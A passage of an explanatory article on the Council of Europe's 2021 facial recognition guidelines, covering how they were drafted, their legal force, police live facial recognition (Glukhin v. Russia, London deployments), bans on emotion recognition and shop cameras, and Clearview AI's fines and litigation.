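# The Council of Europe's 2021 Guidelines on Facial Recognition

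## The treaty, the committee and the making of the guidelines

The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on Facial Recognition* (2021) are sixteen pages of recommendations for anyone who regulates, builds or uses software that recognises faces. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. It had 47 member states when the guidelines came out, and has had 46 since Russia's departure in 2022. The parties to Convention 108, the Council's data protection treaty, meet in a Consultative Committee, which wrote the guidelines and adopted them on 28 January 2021. The Committee's papers carry the abbreviation T-PD. The guidelines' reference number, T-PD(2020)03rev4, contains the year of the first draft, which may be why some accounts date them to 2020.

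The guidelines have four parts. Part I is for legislators and decision-makers. It covers the uses that national law should ban or restrict, the legal basis that police, other public authorities and companies need, and the duty to consult the supervisory authority, the independent national body that enforces data protection law. Part II is for developers, manufacturers and service providers, who should test their systems for differences in accuracy between skin colours, ages and genders, keep a dated record of reliability, and build data protection into the product. Part III applies to all public and private entities that use the technology. It covers notices to the public, storage periods, security and impact assessments. Part IV sets out the rights of the people whose data these entities process, such as access, correction and objection.

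### How facial recognition works

A facial recognition system starts with an image, usually a photograph or a frame of video. Software finds the face and turns its distinctive features into a biometric template, in practice a long list of numbers. The system then compares this template with a stored one and calculates a similarity score. Two photographs of the same person never give exactly the same numbers, so somebody has to choose a threshold at or above which the system reports a match.

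A facial recognition system can produce a false positive, matching two different people, or a false negative, missing a person it should have matched. A higher threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and no setting eliminates both. The Committee suggests in a footnote that legislators, who should set a minimum accuracy for each use, can express accuracy in terms of these two errors.

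*Facial Recognition* (Azria and Wickert, 2019), the expert report on which the Committee built its guidelines, explains where the errors come from. Frédéric Wickert, a consultant and lecturer in artificial intelligence, wrote the technical half. A neural network first learns what a face looks like from labelled photographs (10 million in the report's example). Adding a particular person then takes only seconds, and one photograph may be enough, although several from different angles work better. The output is always a probability, and Wickert calls hoping for a 100% reliable answer "utopian". Results get worse when the training photographs are too few or wrongly labelled, when the stored pictures are old, or when the camera is poor. An ordinary camera also cannot tell a live face from a printed photograph, which makes impersonation easy, so Wickert proposes using an infra-red camera.

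In one demonstration in the report, the software recognises a person from three stored photographs with a reliability score of 93%. An operator can be stricter by requiring a higher score. But a score of 93% does not mean that 93 out of 100 such matches are correct. The share of correct matches depends heavily on how many comparisons the system makes, which depends largely on its purpose.

Verification compares one face with one record to check whether a person is who they claim to be. The gates at the Paris-Charles de Gaulle and Lyon airports do this when they compare a traveller's face with the passport photograph. Identification compares one face with many to find a person's name or record. Live facial recognition does this to everyone who passes a camera, comparing their faces with a watchlist of people the operator is looking for.

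Suppose, as an invented example, that a system wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. At a passport gate, an impostor who takes no special measures has one chance in 100,000 of getting through. If the same software runs behind a street camera with a watchlist of 1,000 people, a passer-by who is not on the list has a 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1%, chance of at least one false match. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which is only approximately true. If 10,000 such people walk past in a day, the operator should expect around 100 false alerts. The Council of Europe's *Facial Recognition* (2020), the first published draft of the guidelines, therefore asked for a specific justification whenever an organisation chose identification even though verification would be enough. The final text lets national laws set different tests of necessity and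 proportionality for the two.

Legally, a photograph of a face is personal data. It becomes biometric data, which has stricter protection, only when someone processes it by technical means that allow the unique identification or authentication of a person. Holiday pictures, for example, are not biometric data until someone runs them through software that extracts templates.

### Convention 108 and its unfinished successor

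The Council of Europe opened Convention 108 for signature on 28 January 1981, forty years to the day before the Committee adopted the guidelines. The treaty binds the states that join it, and states outside Europe can join. By January 2021 it had 55 parties: all 47 member states of the Council, plus Argentina, Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia and Uruguay.

The 1981 text gives special protection to some kinds of data, such as data on health, religious beliefs and criminal convictions. Biometric data is not among them. The Council's member states filled that gap in 2018 with an amending protocol, and Convention 108+ is the usual name for the treaty in its amended form. Its Article 6 adds biometric data that uniquely identifies a person to the specially protected kinds. Much of the guidelines rests on this article and a handful of others in the amended treaty:

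| Article of Convention 108+ | What the Committee draws from it |
|---|---|
| 5 | Consent as the basis for most private use; accurate data; no use incompatible with the original purpose |
| 6 | A legal basis and extra safeguards before anyone processes biometric data |
| 8 | The information that users of the technology owe to the people concerned |
| 9 | Individual rights, including a say before a fully automated decision with significant effects |
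| 10 | The duty to comply and to be able to demonstrate it |
| 11 | The conditions for exceptions, for instance for the police |
| 15(3) | Consultation of the supervisory authority on new laws and measures |

None of these articles was in force when the Committee adopted the guidelines. The protocol takes effect in full once every party to Convention 108 has ratified it. Failing that, it can take effect among the states that have ratified it, provided that there are at least 38 of them and that five years have passed since it opened for signature, which made 10 October 2023 the earliest possible date for partial entry into force. The Council of Europe's *51st meeting of the Bureau* (2020), an abridged report of a December 2020 meeting, lists ten ratifications, the latest by Finland a week earlier. Five states (Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway) had agreed to apply the new text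 provisionally.

Convention 108+ did not have 38 ratifications by the October 2023 target, and progress since has been slow. Moldova ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026) reports that the Committee still counted 34 ratifications in June and urged the remaining parties to ratify. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) for November shows no further ratification of the protocol, and neither do the lists for September and October. By the June count, the convention is four ratifications short of entry into force, more than five years after the Committee wrote guidelines based on it.

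### What legal force the guidelines have

The guidelines are not legally binding. The Committee can advise the parties and make proposals, but it cannot legislate for them, and nobody can sue a police force or a shop for breaching the guidelines themselves. Even if Convention 108+ came into force and bound the states that had ratified it, the guidelines would remain the Committee's advice on how to apply its articles.

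The drafters switch between "should", "shall" and "have to", which can mislead because "shall" creates an obligation in a treaty. In the guidelines, it has force only where a binding law already contains the same rule. Whatever happens to Convention 108+, a company in Italy that wants to scan its customers' faces must comply with Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which prohibits processing biometric data for identification except on listed grounds. A company in Uruguay is subject to Uruguayan law. Member states of the Council are also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Committee added a footnote clarifying that nothing in the guidelines limits that convention.

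Commentators have sometimes confused the guidelines with the treaty. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *A call to action on facial recognition technology*, gave "Convention 108 +" as the name of the guidance, but that is the treaty's name. The firm rightly told its clients that the guidelines are not binding but give an idea of what may be coming.

### From the expert report to the adopted text

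The expert report is dated 13 November 2019. Sandra Azria, a lawyer, wrote its legal half. Her main concern was that people often do not know that a system is scanning them. She cited the cameras at King's Cross in London, where the British supervisory authority had opened an inquiry that August, and a Georgetown University study that found 117 million American adults, about one in two, in facial recognition databases. She doubted that consent could work as a legal basis when a camera processes so many faces so quickly. She also pointed out that a person can change an identity number but not a face. The report gives the two experts' own opinions, not the Council's official policy.

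The first draft of the guidelines followed on 16 June 2020. Parts of it still read like an essay. It cited Cicero on the face as the mirror of the soul and suggested that a blockchain might secure the record of processing, but both passages were later dropped. Outside groups could comment. *Submission to the Council of Europe (CoE) Data Protection Committee* (2020), by the Greek digital rights organisation Homo Digitalis, is dated 4 September.

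Later that month the draft went to the Bureau, the small group that the Committee elects to steer its work between plenaries. The Council of Europe's *50th meeting of the Bureau* (2020) records that Azria presented the draft and that the Bureau, which had the comments by then, asked for a revised version by mid-October. The revised draft came before the plenary of 18 to 20 November, which 182 people attended by video because of the pandemic. According to the Council of Europe's *40th Plenary meeting* (2020), the Committee discussed the draft and sent it back for another revision rather than adopting it, though it adopted guidelines on children's data in education at the same meeting.

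The Bureau finalised the text at its meeting of 16 to 18 December. Participants had until 8 January to confirm it, after which the Secretariat was to put it to the whole Committee for adoption by written procedure, by correspondence and without another debate. The November and December drafts carried the suffixes "rev" and "rev2", and the adopted text is "rev4", so the document was evidently revised again after the December draft.

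### Who was at the table

Four of the seven members of the Bureau that finished the guidelines had joined at the November plenary, representing Germany, Russia, Switzerland and Uruguay. Alessandra Pierucci of Italy stayed on as chair, with Tamar Kaldani of Georgia and Awa Ndiaye of Senegal as vice-chairs. Russia's member was Alan Khubaev, a consultant in the data processing division of the Russian digital ministry. Russia also sent the largest national delegation to the plenary, with fourteen people listed, four of them from Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator. Azria's half of the expert report had mentioned that Russia's central bank had been collecting face, voice, iris and fingerprint data since 2017.

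The Bureau's December meeting had 117 participants, including national delegations from outside the Bureau, the European Commission, Interpol, the Red Cross and campaign groups. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, had gained observer status only at the November plenary, so it had one meeting at which to speak about the draft before the Bureau settled the text. Privacy International sent five people in November and one in December. Observers have no vote. Neither list of participants includes a company that makes facial recognition systems, although the International Chamber of Commerce attended the plenary on behalf of business.

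It is much harder to establish who asked for what. The agenda of the November plenary lists compilations of comments on the education guidelines and on a recommendation about profiling, but for facial recognition it lists only the draft. The abridged reports record decisions but not the positions of delegations, so they do not show whether Khubaev or anyone else on the Bureau pushed for a stricter or looser text.

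## Police cameras in public places

Suppose a police force wants to put live facial recognition cameras outside a city's main railway station, with officers nearby to stop the people the system flags. Anyone can enter and pass through the station forecourt, so it is an uncontrolled environment under the guidelines.

The Council of Europe's Committee wrote that the use of such cameras "should be subject to a democratic debate" and to "the possibility of a moratorium pending complete analysis", but it did not call for a ban. A country could therefore follow this guidance by holding the debate and then going ahead without a pause. The Committee did not specify who should carry out the analysis or when it would count as complete. The clause still went further than the June 2020 draft, which had no provision on live use and did not mention a moratorium.

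The Committee generally reserves identification for law enforcement, so the police have more scope to use it than a shop or a city council. It defines law enforcement broadly, from preventing and prosecuting crimes to maintaining public order. Its definition of law enforcement authorities also includes private bodies that the law authorises to process data for these purposes. A railway company's guards might therefore be allowed to run the cameras if a statute gave them that role, but not on the company's own initiative.

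### What the law has to settle first

In a country that follows the guidelines, parliament would need to pass specific rules for facial recognition in law enforcement, because a general police power to prevent crime would not be enough. For each use, the rules should describe the purpose, set a minimum accuracy, limit how long the police keep photographs, and make it possible to audit the system and trace what it did.

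The law should also contain clear criteria for the watchlist. The Committee's examples are people suspected of severe offences and people who pose a risk to public security. These categories easily cover murder suspects but probably not everyone with an unpaid fine, although the Committee never defines "severe".

Both the watchlist and the deployment must be strictly necessary and proportionate. A police force may have good reason to look for 20 violent offenders but no reason to look for them at a particular station on a Sunday morning, so it must also justify the place and time. The Committee does not explain what "strictly" means. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, interprets the same requirement in EU police law to mean that processing must be indispensable. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023)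 reproduces the Board's guidance, under which lawmakers should consider alternatives such as more staff, more frequent patrols or better street lighting.

Consent cannot normally replace these rules because, in the Committee's view, a public authority has too much power over the person it is asking. Someone who fears the consequences of refusing a police officer has not agreed freely. At a station, a commuter may also have no way to reach the train without passing the cameras. In its rules for companies, the Committee adds that walking through a scanned area does not count as explicit consent.

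Other public bodies need their own explicit legal basis for using facial recognition, and security alone will rarely justify it. The Committee normally opposes face-scanning cameras at the entrances of schools and other public buildings where less intrusive methods exist. A school, for example, can usually employ a receptionist or issue badges.

The government must consult the supervisory authority on the draft law. The authority must also be told in advance about any trial or deployment and have access to the impact assessments, audits and reports, so the police cannot avoid scrutiny by calling a deployment an experiment. But the Guidelines do not give the authority a veto.

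### What the police have to do

Before installing the cameras, the police must carry out an impact assessment explaining why the deployment is strictly necessary and how they will reduce the risks to privacy, free expression, assembly, movement and equal treatment. Cameras at a station can affect freedom of assembly because demonstrators often arrive by train. The police may write the assessment themselves or leave it to an independent body or auditor, but they must involve the people affected. They should then publish the result so that the public can comment on the proposed deployment, and repeat the assessment at regular intervals.

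Travellers must receive notice in two layers. Signs near the cameras should state the operation's purpose, duration and area, and the authority in charge. At the entry points, the police should display the full information that Article 8 of Convention 108+ requires. The watchlist can stay confidential where publishing it would defeat its purpose.

Covert use is possible only when it is strictly necessary and proportionate to prevent an imminent and substantial risk to public security, and the police must document that risk beforehand. A credible warning of an attack on the station might meet this condition, but a search for shoplifters would not.

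The storage rules depend on the result of the comparison:

- If there is no match, the system must delete the passer-by's template automatically. The June 2020 draft had asked only that a company "attempt" to remove such data as soon as possible.
- If there is a match, the police may keep the template for a strictly limited time that the law sets, and the match report for a limited time too.
- Once the operation has served its purpose, the police must delete the watchlist and the templates in any case.

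The last rule would prevent the force from building a permanent watchlist and taking it from station to station. But the scanning could still be unjustified, even with automatic deletion. The Board considers scanning a face a serious interference with a person's rights, even if the system finds no match and deletes the template at once.

The police must protect the data they hold against theft and misuse, and report serious breaches to the supervisory authority. The Committee names two attacks specific to facial recognition: presentation attacks, such as showing the camera a printed photograph, and morphing attacks, in which someone blends two faces into one picture so that both people match it. The police should also train their staff, publish reports on how they use the system, and check a product's accuracy before buying it.

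### False alerts and the officer's decision

A hypothetical example shows why accuracy needs so much attention. If 20,000 people walk past the cameras in a day, 10 of them are on the watchlist, and the system detects 90% of those 10 but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will correctly flag 9 people and wrongly flag about 20.

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
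| Alert | 9 | about 20 | about 29 |
| No alert | 1 | about 19,970 | about 19,971 |
| Total | 10 | 19,990 | 20,000 |

Fewer than one alert in three is correct, although a supplier could truthfully advertise that the system handles 99.9% of innocent passers-by correctly. Innocent people outnumber wanted people by about 2,000 to one, so an error rate of 0.1% produces more false alerts than true ones.

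With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, there would be about 2 false alerts and 9 true ones. But if only one wanted person came past that day, even this better system would produce more false alerts than true ones on average. A legal minimum for accuracy is therefore useful but cannot guarantee that most alerts will be right. That also depends on where the police put the cameras and whom they are looking for, which is a practical reason for the rules on watchlists, place and time.

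The Committee wants facial recognition to be as reliable as possible. It asks the police to check the quality of watchlist photographs, because poor pictures cause more errors, and to take reasonable steps after a false match to prevent another. It also wants human operators to "play a decisive role" in what happens after an alert. At the station, an officer should compare the pictures, look at the person and be free to take no action.

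In the example, an officer who stops everyone the system flags would stop about 20 innocent people. The Committee says that acting solely on a match can count as a solely automated decision, even though an officer carries it out. Article 9 of Convention 108+ then entitles the person stopped to have their views taken into account. In practice, the officer would have to listen if the person says the photograph shows somebody else, and consider any proof they offer. It may be hard to establish afterwards whether the officer relied on anything besides the match, unless the force records the reasons for each stop.

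People scanned by the cameras have the usual rights, such as access and objection, and can also ask for an explanation of the reasoning behind the processing. After a false match, they can ask the police to correct the data to prevent another. The law can restrict these rights for police purposes, but the police must still tell people that they can complain to the supervisory authority and seek a remedy. The right of access has little practical use for the thousands who pass without an alert, because the system should already have deleted their templates.

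### *Glukhin v. Russia*

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom the authorities were prosecuting over protests. The figure held a banner saying that Kotov faced up to five years in prison. An anti-extremism police unit found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel and identified him in less than two days. A week after the demonstration, police arrested him at an underground station. He said they told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not notifying the authorities of his one-man demonstration.

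Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, since Russian law did not require them to record its use. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, because nothing else explained how they had identified him so fast and the Russian government neither denied it nor offered another explanation. Other judges might be less willing to infer this, but they would not need to if the police's use of the technology were traceable, as the Committee demands.

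On 4 July 2023 the Court held unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It said that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification. The police had used it against a peaceful protester for an offence that was not criminal under Russian law, and the data revealed his political opinions. The Court warned that such use could discourage others from protesting. It awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 for costs. The Court still had jurisdiction because the events happened before Russia's departure.

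The Court expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition is justified in general. It had "strong doubts" that Russian law was precise enough, but it based its ruling on the lack of necessity in Glukhin's case. Cocito's *Glukhin v. Russia* (2024) points out that the Court considered the technology highly intrusive without finding it inconsistent with fundamental rights. The judgment would therefore not stop the force in the station example from looking for murder suspects under a detailed law with strong safeguards, but it would be a serious obstacle to using the cameras to pick out peaceful demonstrators.

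The judgment quotes the guidelines at length, including the passages on a moratorium and on watchlists. The Court refers back to that quotation only once, when it calls the measures against Glukhin "particularly intrusive", and it did not check Russian law against the guidelines point by point. The citation is still significant because it used a non-binding text in a binding judgment. The guidelines had little visible influence in Moscow, where all of the roughly 175,000 surveillance cameras already had live facial recognition by September 2020, while the Committee was still drafting them.

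### Live facial recognition in Britain

The United Kingdom is a party to Convention 108, and London's Metropolitan Police makes heavy use of live facial recognition. The force's report *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests to the technology between September 2024 and September 2025. *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, also from the force, gives a total of more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024. It also reports that more than three million faces passed the cameras in 2025, resulting in 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest.

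That is a false-alert rate of about 0.0004%, roughly 250 times lower than in the station example. With 20,000 passers-by a day, the force would expect about one false alert every twelve days, and false alerts would no longer outnumber true ones. On these figures, the stronger objections to London's cameras concern who is on the watchlists and how many innocent people the police scan. The figures do not show how many wanted people walked past undetected, which is much harder to measure. They also do not show whether errors fall equally on everyone. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight out of ten false alerts involved Black people, though the police called the sample very small.

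Even when errors are rare, they can have serious consequences for the person stopped. In February 2024 the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers near London Bridge questioned him and asked him to prove his identity, then threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Although humans were involved throughout, Thompson still had to prove that he was not the man on the list.

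Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in court and lost in April 2026. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) describes a policy that the force adopted in September 2024, after Thompson's stop. The policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations such as major events, and where intelligence indicates that a particular person is likely to be present. It sets criteria for watchlists and requires a proportionality assessment for every deployment that considers the effect on protest. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of people it does not match.

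The judges found these limits clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They did not decide whether the policy was proportionate, because the claimants had not raised that point. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. LBC reported that both claimants said they would seek to challenge the ruling.

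The Metropolitan Police meets several of the Committee's conditions, such as putting up signs and having trained officers review every alert. But the Committee wanted the law to set the watchlist criteria, and in London the police set them in their own policy. The watchlists also seem to reach beyond the Committee's examples. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* says that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaches of their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Checking on sex offenders may well protect the public, but it is a different task from finding suspects, and a specific law should settle whether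 it justifies scanning a crowd.

The Metropolitan Police mounted live facial recognition cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Home Office says crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, but that comparison alone cannot show that the cameras caused the fall.

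The other project was a real version of the station example. British Transport Police, which polices the railways, scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of about £320,000. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. These results make it hard to argue that the cameras were strictly necessary where the police put them, although a trial can be worth running even if it fails. The force nevertheless announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* that it would extend the trial. The Metropolitan Police plans cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

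Britain has had a form of the debate that the Committee asked for, but without a moratorium. The government consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, published on 4 November 2026, promised a specific law and an independent oversight body. The Home Office concedes that the existing rules form a "vast patchwork", but it is also spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans available to police in England and Wales. Big Brother Watch wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using facial recognition until Parliament has legislated.

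The planned law would allow police to use the technology only when they believe that wanted people "could be present" in an area. At a big railway station that is nearly always true, so the condition would do little to limit police unless the law also contained a demanding test of necessity. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but found that they lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, he noted that practice differs between forces and asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

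## Emotion recognition, shop cameras and scraped photographs

The guidelines give companies much less freedom to use facial recognition than they give the police. Companies normally need the consent of everyone whose face they process, and the Committee wants some uses banned.

### Software that scores job applicants

Before the Committee adopted its text, companies already sold software that analysed job applicants' faces in recorded video interviews and scored them for enthusiasm or calmness. Leslie (2020), in *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, mentioned emotion detection at job interviews and unlocking an iPhone as examples of how common face analysis had become.

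The Guidelines define affect recognition as the use of technology to try to identify or classify human emotion. They consider linking it to recruitment, insurance or education, for instance, very risky and say that such links "should be prohibited". The employer's software falls under this rule.

It is less clear whether the Committee wanted to ban affect recognition as such. Read literally, the sentence prohibits only the linking, so it would not stop a video game from reacting to a player's smile. But the words "for instance" leave the list open, so a bank that scored loan applicants in the same way would probably be covered too. The Council's press release applied the ban to affect recognition technologies in general, and gave employment, insurance and education as fields where they are risky. BDK Advokati's *Council of Europe's useful guidance concerning facial recognition* also reads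 the guidelines as a general ban, but the narrower reading fits the adopted wording better.

The June 2020 draft had also named policing, but the Committee removed it. Biometric Update's *Council of Europe warns against biometrics-based emotion recognition* (2021) still listed policing among the prohibited links. The phrase "for instance" could be read to cover a police force that scans suspects for signs of nervousness, but the deletion weakens that reading.

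The draft also said that the claims made for affect recognition "are not supported by sound scientific evidence". The final Guidelines reduce this criticism to the word "arguably", saying that the technology can be used "to arguably detect" feelings and personality. But their demand is firmer than the draft's, which said only that such links "would be likely to be prohibited".

The guidelines mention affect recognition by name, so a supplier would gain little under them by arguing that its software never identifies anyone and is therefore not facial recognition. That argument could work better under a national law that gives extra protection only to data that uniquely identify a person.

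### What a face reveals about emotion

The scientific criticism that the Committee dropped was largely justified. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The studies tested whether people who feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise make the expression traditionally associated with that emotion. The average correlation between the expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31, so one explains about 10% of the variation in the other. People showed the expected expression in about 22% of the cases in which they felt the emotion, so software that looked only for these expressions would miss nearly four cases in five.

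Psychologists who believe that each basic emotion has its own expression reply that the typical expression may exist but often stay hidden, because people control their feelings, cultures have different rules about showing them, and facial muscles vary. Even if they are right, this does not help the employer, whose software can analyse only what the applicant's face shows.

More recent work suggests that faces do carry some information about emotion. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan, who also reported what they felt. The study found 21 dimensions of emotion in these reports, and facial expressions predicted at least 12 of them. But a pattern across thousands of reactions may be a poor guide to one applicant's feelings, and the study found large individual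 differences in what people experienced. Many facial movements also differed in intensity between Japan and the Western countries while representing similar feelings, so software calibrated in one country could misjudge applicants from another.

Employers are often interested in positive feelings such as enthusiasm, which are especially hard to tell apart. *More than just smiling* compared 22 positive emotions and found that people were 28% more likely to raise their cheeks when amused than across the whole set. If all 22 emotions were equally common, seeing raised cheeks would increase the probability of amusement from about 4.5% to 5.8%. The researchers call the effects small. They point out that contrasts are much stronger between prototypical expressions, with frowning 200% more likely when people pose anger than when they pose other basic emotions. That contrast is of little use in job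 interviews, where few applicants pose anger. Even a perfect measurement of nervousness would not show whether a nervous applicant would be good at the job.

### Age, sex, beliefs and other traits

The Committee also wants to prohibit facial recognition used solely to determine someone's age, sex, skin colour, ethnic or racial origin, state of health, social condition, or religious and other beliefs. Nobody can reliably tell a person's religion from their face, but software can still guess, and a wrong guess can do as much harm as a right one.

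The June 2020 draft made an exception only for medical research. The final text permits any such use if the law provides appropriate safeguards "to avoid any risk of discrimination", and mentions medical research only as an example in a footnote. The exception therefore covers many more purposes, but its condition is strict. If "any risk" is taken literally, hardly any law could satisfy it. The word "sole" may create another loophole, because a company that recognises returning customers and estimates their ages at the same time could claim that estimating age was not its only purpose.

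Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (2026) reports that average errors and demographic disparities are falling among the newest age-estimation products tested by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a test named after Challenge 25, the practice of asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age, the best product had a false-positive rate of about 1.7%. These improvements make age checks more defensible, but under the guidelines a shop that uses facial recognition solely to estimate age would still need a law that provides safeguards.

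Elsewhere, the Committee allows companies to use facial recognition for "categorisation" if people consent and take part knowingly. Biometric categorisation means establishing whether someone belongs to a group with a predefined characteristic, such as an age band. If a customer agrees to an age check at a self-service till, the check therefore falls under both this permission and the ban on determining age. The Committee does not explain how to reconcile the two. The most sensible reading is that the listed traits require both consent and a law with safeguards, while consent is enough for other categories, though few of those would be commercially useful.

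### A shopping mall looking for known shoplifters

The Committee says that private entities "shall not deploy" facial recognition in uncontrolled environments, and gives shopping malls as its example. It objects particularly to using the technology for private security, marketing and finding "persons of interest". This rules out a mall using cameras at its entrances to recognise people from stored photographs of those its guards have caught stealing.

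The reason is that the mall would need explicit, specific, free and informed consent from every visitor, since the cameras have to scan everyone to find a handful of shoplifters. A sign at the door is not enough, because walking past the cameras does not count as explicit consent, whether at the mall or at the station. Visitors also need an alternative that is easy to use. If it took much longer than the face scan, the choice would not be genuine. The mall could open an entrance without cameras, but shoplifters would use it to avoid being scanned.

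A gym can easily meet the same conditions if it lets members open a turnstile with either their face or a card. Members know about the system, and the gym does not need to scan anyone else. The gym still could not reuse the templates for an incompatible purpose, and it would need separate consent to give them to another company. The need for separate consent would also hinder a watchlist shared by several shops, even if each shop had somehow obtained consent for its own cameras.

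The more permissive June 2020 draft assumed that shops could use facial recognition on customers, and suggested that it might not need to be as reliable there as at a cash dispenser or in a search for wanted criminals. It acknowledged that people might be unable to give or refuse consent meaningfully in private spaces open to the public. But where explicit consent was impossible, it let companies commit instead to using the data in ways compatible with the context in which they had collected it. The final text omits this alternative, under which a mall could have argued that catching thieves was compatible with running its business.

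The Committee bases its consent rule on Article 5 of Convention 108+, but that article also permits processing on another legitimate basis laid down by law. A parliament could therefore disregard the Committee's advice and allow shops to use facial recognition to look for violent repeat offenders, without necessarily breaching the treaty. The case for such a law would be strongest where thieves threaten staff, but a false match could lead a private guard, who is less accountable than a police officer, to throw out an innocent customer.

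### A search engine built from other people's photographs

Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017, uses software to collect images of faces from the public internet. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) describes how the system works. Clearview extracts a template from each face and stores it with the image and related data in a searchable database. When a client uploads a photograph, the system returns similar faces with information about where they came from. Clearview says it has collected more than 60 billion images. It markets the service mainly to law enforcement, but the Austrian privacy group noyb says that companies such as Walmart and Bank of America have used it too.

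The Council of Europe's Committee insists on a specific legal basis before anyone extracts templates from images taken for another purpose, even though an investigator who has a photograph but no name might find such templates very useful. It says that posting a picture on social media or a photo-sharing site does not by itself make extracting templates lawful, even if the person in the picture made it public. The same applies to surveillance camera footage.

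Someone who posts a holiday picture wants friends, and perhaps strangers, to look at it, but has not asked to become searchable by face. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), cites a 2021 decision in which the French supervisory authority said that people with photographs online do not reasonably expect a company to put those photographs into a facial recognition system for the police. In many cases someone else, such as a friend or a newspaper, posted the picture.

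The guidelines make an exception for extracting templates from existing image databases for an overriding legitimate purpose, such as law enforcement or medicine, if the law provides for it and the use is strictly necessary and proportionate. A parliament might, for example, let police search driving licence photographs for a murder suspect. It would be much harder to show that investigating crime strictly requires a private company to hold templates of everyone whose picture it can find.

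Clearview has police forces as clients, but according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Dutch supervisory authority refused to apply the law-enforcement exception because the company created and maintained the database as a private entity. In its May 2024 decision, summarised by the European Data Protection Board, the authority found that Clearview had no legal basis, processed biometric data unlawfully and failed to answer two people who asked for access to their data. It fined the company €30.5 million.

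The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) put Clearview's total fines from France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands at nearly €100 million. Clearview did not challenge the EU decisions but has largely ignored them.

| Country | Main fine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | Clearview did not challenge it |
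| Greece | €20 million (2022), with an order to delete data | The authority failed to deliver the decision to the company |
| France | €20 million (2022) | Still unpaid in September 2024 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024), with four orders to end violations | The authority did not expect Clearview to pay |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million (2022), with an enforcement notice | Still in the courts |

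The French and Dutch entries rely on DutchNews.nl (2024), and the Greek one on Vlačihová, who notes that Clearview has never appointed the EU representative that the law requires. Without one, authorities have trouble even serving papers on the company. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria, where some data protection violations are crimes. Managers could then be held personally liable and even imprisoned, which may deter them more than fines that the company leaves unpaid.

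The British fine is the only one of the five that Clearview has challenged in court. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British supervisory authority, had no jurisdiction over the company. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It held that monitoring behaviour, which brings a foreign company under the law, can include automatically collecting and sorting data for later use, even if no human is watching. Clearview received permission to appeal that December (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

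The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, expected wide interest among data protection lawyers because the case concerns the reach of both British and EU law. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the parties dispute whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reported that Clearview says it does not monitor behaviour and that having to delete the data could end its business. The court had not given judgment by early December. Even if the ICO wins, the lower tribunal must still decide whether the fine and the enforcement notice were justified.

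### What developers have to do

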